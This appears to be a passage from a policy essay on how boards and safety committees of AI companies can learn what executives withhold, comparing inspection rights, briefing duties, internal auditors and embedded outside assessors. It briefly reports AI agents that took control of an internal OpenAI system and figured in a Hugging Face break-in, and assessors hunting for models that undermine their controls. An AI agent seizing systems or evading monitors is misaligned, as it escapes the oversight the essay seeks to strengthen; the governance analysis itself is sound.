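In 63% of meetings, these directors asked for more information, took an initiative or departed from the chief executive's proposal at least once. But Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach counted requests about subjects already under discussion, so their figures can't show how often directors discovered something that management had left off the agenda. Chief executives also attended nearly every meeting, although Israeli law barred them from being directors of these companies. The directors therefore had few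 formal opportunities to confer without them.

The sample is small and unusual. The state wholly owned nine of the eleven companies, and directors earned between $185 and $350 a meeting. Minutes also leave out phone calls and dinners, which mattered a good deal at OpenAI. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach argue that the boards resembled others in size and behaviour. If so, directors will find a right to inspect documents much more useful for checking what executives tell them than for discovering what executives leave out.

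### Briefing before the event

A duty to brief puts the burden on the executives:

> At least 14 days before the company announces a new product, lets outsiders use one, transfers one to another company or restarts a test after a security breach, the chief executive must send every member of the overseer a written account of the plan, its safety reviews and any unresolved objections. Without this notice, the company may go ahead only if a majority of the members agree.

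Under this clause, OpenAI's directors would have heard about ChatGPT by 16 November 2022. They had the power to delay its release but probably would not have done so, since developers already had access to the underlying model. They could still have asked how the company would handle a sudden rush of users.

The clause omits the word "major" on purpose. OpenAI used that word in its 2024 promise to brief the safety committee, and an honest executive who saw ChatGPT as only a research preview could have kept such a promise without mentioning ChatGPT. A safer trigger is an event anyone can observe, such as a member of the public gaining access to the product. The drawback is that directors will receive notices about many products that turn out not to matter.

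At Axon, an email sent on 31 May would have meant an announcement no earlier than 14 June. The ethics board could have made its case against drones in schools before Smith committed himself publicly. It could not have stopped him, because its members were only advisers. Smith already knew that most of them opposed even the narrower police pilot. But he paused the project within days of the public criticism, so he might have listened to the same criticism in private.

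Axon might also have ignored the deadline. Directors can discipline an executive who does that, but an advisory panel would have to sue, and few unpaid or lightly paid experts would do so over two weeks. A more practical penalty would release the panel's members from their confidentiality agreements as soon as the company breaks the rule. Axon would then have had to weigh an early announcement against the risk that its advisers would denounce the plan first.

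In two other cases, the list of triggers would have to be longer or bind more people. Meta's Oversight Board needed notice of policy changes, not product changes. Two weeks' notice would have given it time to publish an opinion on the January 2025 changes, though Meta could have disregarded that opinion. DeepMind Health's reviewers needed a promise from Alphabet itself, and even with one they could have done little more than object in public.

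If Altman did not know about Microsoft's test in India, he could not have briefed the directors on it, so OpenAI's contract with Microsoft would have needed to require Microsoft to report such tests.

The clause might have made the most difference in July 2026. OpenAI resumed its tests on 7 July, two days after its leaders learned that agents had taken control of an internal system. The clause would have kept the tests paused until 19 July, after the Hugging Face break-in, unless the Safety and Security Committee agreed to restart them earlier. The committee might well have agreed, since managers would have assured it that they had fixed the weaknesses. But its members could first have asked what the agents had done with that access, and someone might then have gone back to the responders' findings of 27 June.

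The leaders who would have written a briefing apparently had not recognised the signs of May and June, so no briefing could have included them. But executives knew about the two employees' emails. An account of "any unresolved objections" should have included the emails if the executives saw them as objections and not as a question they had already answered.

### Why an executive might keep quiet

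Executives sometimes say nothing because they forget or think a matter is trivial. They may also have a reason to withhold information, even from directors they respect. In *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007), the economists Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira start from the fact that a board both advises and monitors the chief executive. A chief executive who shares more information gets better advice but also makes it easier for the board to intervene. Being candid with an independent board is riskier because it monitors more closely. Adams and Ferreira conclude that shareholders can sometimes do better with a board that is friendlier to management.

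Suppose, for example, that a chief executive values control over a decision at 50 points. The board's advice would add another 20, but only if the chief executive shares everything with the board and then keeps control.

| Board | Chief executive keeps quiet | Chief executive shares everything |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 90% chance of keeping control × 50 = 45 | 80% × 70 = 56 |
| Demanding | 80% × 50 = 40 | 50% × 70 = 35 |

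A chief executive does better by sharing information with a friendly board and keeping quiet with a demanding one, so the directors who most want the information don't get it. Altman's plan to donate to Will Hurd's campaign is a small example of what a chief executive can lose by being open, because the directors talked him out of it.

A duty to brief changes the chief executive's calculation only if the penalty for breaking it is large enough. The chief executive facing the demanding board gains 5 points by keeping quiet, so the penalty multiplied by the chance of discovery has to be more than 5. If the directors would discover one omission in ten, the penalty has to exceed 50 points, which is the full value of control. If they would discover half, a penalty above 10 points is enough.

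A duty to brief works best for events that nobody can hide. The directors were bound to find out about ChatGPT once the public could use it, so even a mild penalty might have prompted Altman to mention it. They were much less likely to find out that a safety board had not approved two enhancements. For facts like that, a duty to brief also needs an independent source that makes discovery more likely.

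The duty also can't make an executive candid. A chief executive can send the required document on time and still withhold the private doubts that would have been most useful to the directors. Some executives may avoid learning awkward facts so that they don't have to report them.

In a related model in *Strong Managers, Weak Boards?* (Adams and Ferreira, 2009), an ownership stake and the private benefits of the job have opposite effects on a chief executive's willingness to share information. This is probably because an owner profits from good advice, while someone who mainly values being in charge has more to fear from an attentive board. Altman had no shares in OpenAI, so on this reasoning he had less financial motive than most chief executives to be open with his directors, though this is a prediction from theory, not evidence of what he was thinking.

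The theory fits advisory panels less well. Axon's ethics board could not take a decision away from Smith, so he should have had little to lose by being open, and for four years Axon was fairly open. Consulting the board in June 2022 would have delayed his announcement and perhaps lost him the attention it was bound to get so soon after Uvalde.

### Two existing rules

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, already requires regular reports to directors. As enacted, it makes large developers of the most advanced models give employees who work on serious safety risks an anonymous channel for reporting concerns. At least once a quarter, the company must share those reports and its responses with its officers and directors. It does not have to share a report with an officer or director whom the employee has accused of wrongdoing.

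The last provision is well designed, because it lets an accusation against a chief executive reach the rest of the board without going to the chief executive first. The rest of the rule is narrower than it sounds. It covers dangers from a "catastrophic risk", which the Act defines as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It also covers breaches of the Act, including a developer's failure to follow its own published safety framework. A worry about patchy monitoring may not qualify under either.

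OpenAI's two worried employees emailed executives directly, so this rule probably did not require the company to pass their warnings on. Another weakness is that the Act requires a report in each quarter but does not fix the interval between reports. If a company sent its second-quarter report in April, a concern an employee raised in late May could lawfully reach the directors as late as 30 September. In 2026 that would have been more than two months after the Hugging Face break-in.

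The Act refers to the directors of the developer, which at OpenAI means the company's board, not the nonprofit's. This makes little practical difference, because nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors sit on both boards, according to the campaign page *OpenAI Report Card*, and Kolter is also entitled to the company board's regular information. Enforcement is a bigger concern, because the Act's fines of up to $1 million appear to apply to breaches of the duties to publish documents, report incidents and follow the safety framework, not to breaches of the duty to keep directors informed.

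Anthropic has a different kind of rule. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of trustees who elect some of the company's directors and have no financial stake in it. In 2023, Anthropic wrote that the trustees would receive notice of certain actions that could significantly alter the company or its business. Its description didn't list those actions or include a number of days for the notice. The rule would plausibly cover a merger, but probably not a product that executives regarded as routine, so a rule like this might not have covered ChatGPT.

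Anthropic's safety policy was more specific. Under its October 2024 version, executives who decided to proceed with a model after assessing its capabilities had to share the decision with both the directors and the Trust before going ahead. They also had to send the underlying report and the feedback on it, so the trustees received the evidence and any objections from others along with the decision. But executives could send all of this just an hour before going ahead, and a company's own policy is easier to change than a statute.

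The Trust's main power is to choose directors, which is a slow way to respond to a launch planned for next week. The trustees can also speak publicly. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) closes with their commentary, but the company publishes that report.

Under SB 53, directors may not hear employees' concerns until months after they are raised. The trustees learn of decisions in advance, but from the executives who made them. An AI company's board could get both early notice and employees' own concerns by requiring executives to forward any employee's safety warning within a few days, whichever channel the employee used.

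### Auditors who answer to the board

An independent source could take this form:

> The overseer appoints and pays a safety audit team, and only the overseer can dismiss it. The team may read any safety record and speak privately with any employee. It reports every quarter, and within two days if it finds a serious breach or a false statement made to the overseer. If executives obstruct the team, they must stop the work concerned until they cooperate.

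Large companies have long had internal audit teams for their finances. In *AGI labs need an internal audit function* (2023), the AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett proposed a similar team for companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of work. The team would be independent of senior management, continually assess how well the company manages risk, and report directly to the board. Schuett also suggested that whistleblowers could bring their concerns to it.

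At OpenAI in 2022 and 2023, such a team of auditors would have had a good chance of noticing the missing approvals if it had compared the safety board's records with what Altman told the directors. The auditors could have asked Kwon and Murati about GPT-4 Turbo separately and in private. The employee who happened to tell McCauley about the test in India could have gone to them. In 2026 the two employees who emailed executives could have written to the auditors as well.

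An auditor who read the staff's records from both late May and 27 June might also have seen a pattern that executives missed. That is far from certain, since trained responders closer to the events did not see how much it mattered.

Schuett acknowledges that an internal audit team costs money and adds friction, and that its value depends on the skill and willingness of its members. He also finds little empirical evidence for the benefits he describes, and thinks companies should treat internal audit as one extra layer of defence.

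DeepMind Health's panel shows the limits of hiring independent experts, because it could already do so and those experts could not see plans at Google or Alphabet. An audit team inside Axon might well have heard about the drone announcement from staff, but perhaps no earlier than the board did, because Smith seems to have decided on it within a week of the shooting in Uvalde.

Auditors also need an overseer with the time to read their reports and the money to hire them instead of borrowing staff from the company.

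### Outside assessors inside the companies

Since September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI have also tried letting assessors from other organisations work inside the company. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what these assessors should see or how they should report. The arrangements so far differ a good deal, especially in whether the assessors report to directors.

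Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, would get access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR staff received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can redact confidential details. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

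An independent source is most useful when it disagrees with management, as METR soon did. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. A director who had read only the company's report would have had only management's view on whether the models had crossed it.

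METR writes mainly for the public. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely state their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted from the public version most of the evidence they had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done this, and did. It is unclear whether Anthropic's directors or trustees receive the unredacted version. The directors could probably insist on it, because Anthropic is also a Delaware corporation.

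OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire in November to act as assessors. At least one of them, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, reports to directors. Under the terms Transluce published in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the Safety and Security Committee will receive its complete, unredacted findings. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions directly to the committee if its contacts and OpenAI's executives do not resolve them.

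This matters because Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and most of the activity in the Hugging Face break-in came from such a model. The committee may be the only body outside OpenAI's management that sees what Transluce finds about these models.

The pilot is modest, though. It lasts six weeks from early December and covers OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception and manipulation. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides whether to grant any further access they request. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, but it will publicly report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

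The other three agreements are aimed at different readers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms under which Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly inform OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them, and will publish their results. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. Its remit includes failures that the company's own tests and monitors missed. OpenAI may also have arranged for the committee to see this work, but the published aims do not depend on it.

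Assessors would need to speak freely with employees to be a good source of bad news. Apollo Research's staff may talk to people whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they have to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee could not use this route to warn someone without alerting management. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained to NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

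There is a good case for having outsiders present before a model is finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing a final model shortly before release could not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. An assessor with METR's current remit might have found the message that an agent left in May during training, but perhaps only weeks later. The assessor would then have needed to know whom to tell, because a phone call would serve a director much better than a published report.

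### The cases compared

The table applies the three model clauses to each case. A "yes" means the overseer would probably have learned the main fact before the decision or event, or in time to correct the result. The last column assumes the overseer did learn it in time.

| Case | Right to inspect | Duty to brief | Independent source | What the overseer could have done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Health's move to Google | No | Only if it bound Alphabet | Unlikely | Object in public |
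| Axon's school drones | No | Yes | Possibly | Object, but not stop it |
| Meta's cross-check | Yes, if it asked for internal reviews | Possibly | Yes | Make better recommendations |
| Meta's policy changes, 2025 | No | Only if it covered policy | Unlikely | Advise |
| ChatGPT | No | Yes | Probably | Delay the launch |
| GPT-4 enhancements | Yes | No, if the briefing was wrong | Yes | Hold back two of them |
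| Test in India | Unlikely | Only if it bound Microsoft | Possibly | Press Microsoft to stop |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Yes | Partly | Yes | Require a review |
| OpenAI Startup Fund | Only with a reason to ask | Only if it covered conflicts | Probably | Require a change of owner |
| OpenAI agents, May and June 2026 | No | No | Possibly | Ask for an investigation |
| OpenAI agents, 5 July 2026 | Only with a reason to ask | Yes | Yes | Delay the restart, if its powers cover tests |
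| OpenAI employees' emails | Only with a reason to ask | Probably | Yes, if they used it | Ask for better monitoring |

Two of these judgements are less certain than they look. An audit team gets a "yes" for 5 July because OpenAI's incident responders had a record of the breach, but the auditors would have had only two days to read it and contact the committee. For the Startup Fund, a conflict-of-interest rule that covered only financial interests might have failed, since Altman says he never received money from the fund. The rule should cover anything an executive owns or controls in connection with the company, profitable or not.

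The last column depends more on the overseer's powers than on information. At most, the clauses could have helped DeepMind Health's reviewers and Axon's ethics board make a better-informed protest. OpenAI's directors could have delayed a launch or demanded a review, so learning a missing fact could have changed the outcome.

### Leaks, overload, delay and meddling

Executives have reasonable objections to all three remedies. One is that competitors may also learn whatever directors and assessors learn. On 4 December 2026 Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused to give a British parliamentary committee the unredacted METR report, because the information could help other developers move faster. She accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to verify. Liam Byrne (2026), who chairs the committee, replied the same day that a company can leave information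 unpublished and still show it to an overseer in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

Byrne's argument is even stronger for directors, who owe the company legal duties that members of parliament do not. A company can also let directors read sensitive files on its own premises and devices, as OpenAI plans to do with Transluce. The risk of leaks is greater when a director has ties to a rival. Zilis, for example, worked for Elon Musk's companies while she sat on OpenAI's board, and Musk later founded a competing AI company. In such cases the other directors should decide what their colleague may see, because a chief executive could easily use concern about leaks as an excuse to keep an awkward director uninformed.

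Overload is harder to deal with. A company that releases products every week would send its part-time directors many notices under the model clause. An executive could also hide a failed test on page 300 of a briefing that is complete and on time. It would help if each notice began with one page listing failed or unfinished safety checks and the names of staff who objected. Someone other than the directors would still have to read the rest, which is another reason for the overseer to have its own staff.

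Two weeks' notice can slow a company down, which would hardly have mattered to Axon but could matter to an AI developer in a close race. However, executives usually know about a launch well over two weeks in advance, and the notice period can run while engineers finish the product. The clause also allows a majority to waive the wait, which the company would need for an urgent security fix. Kolter's testimony that OpenAI accepted his committee's delays is mildly encouraging.

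Directors who know more may also start to manage. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach found in the Israeli minutes that boards took an initiative of their own on 8.1% of items, which suggests that the line between overseeing and managing was never strict. An occasional initiative does no harm, but if members of a safety committee tell engineers how to repair a failed test, they will later have to judge their own repair. The committee can reasonably ask why the test failed and refuse to let it restart until the answer is convincing.
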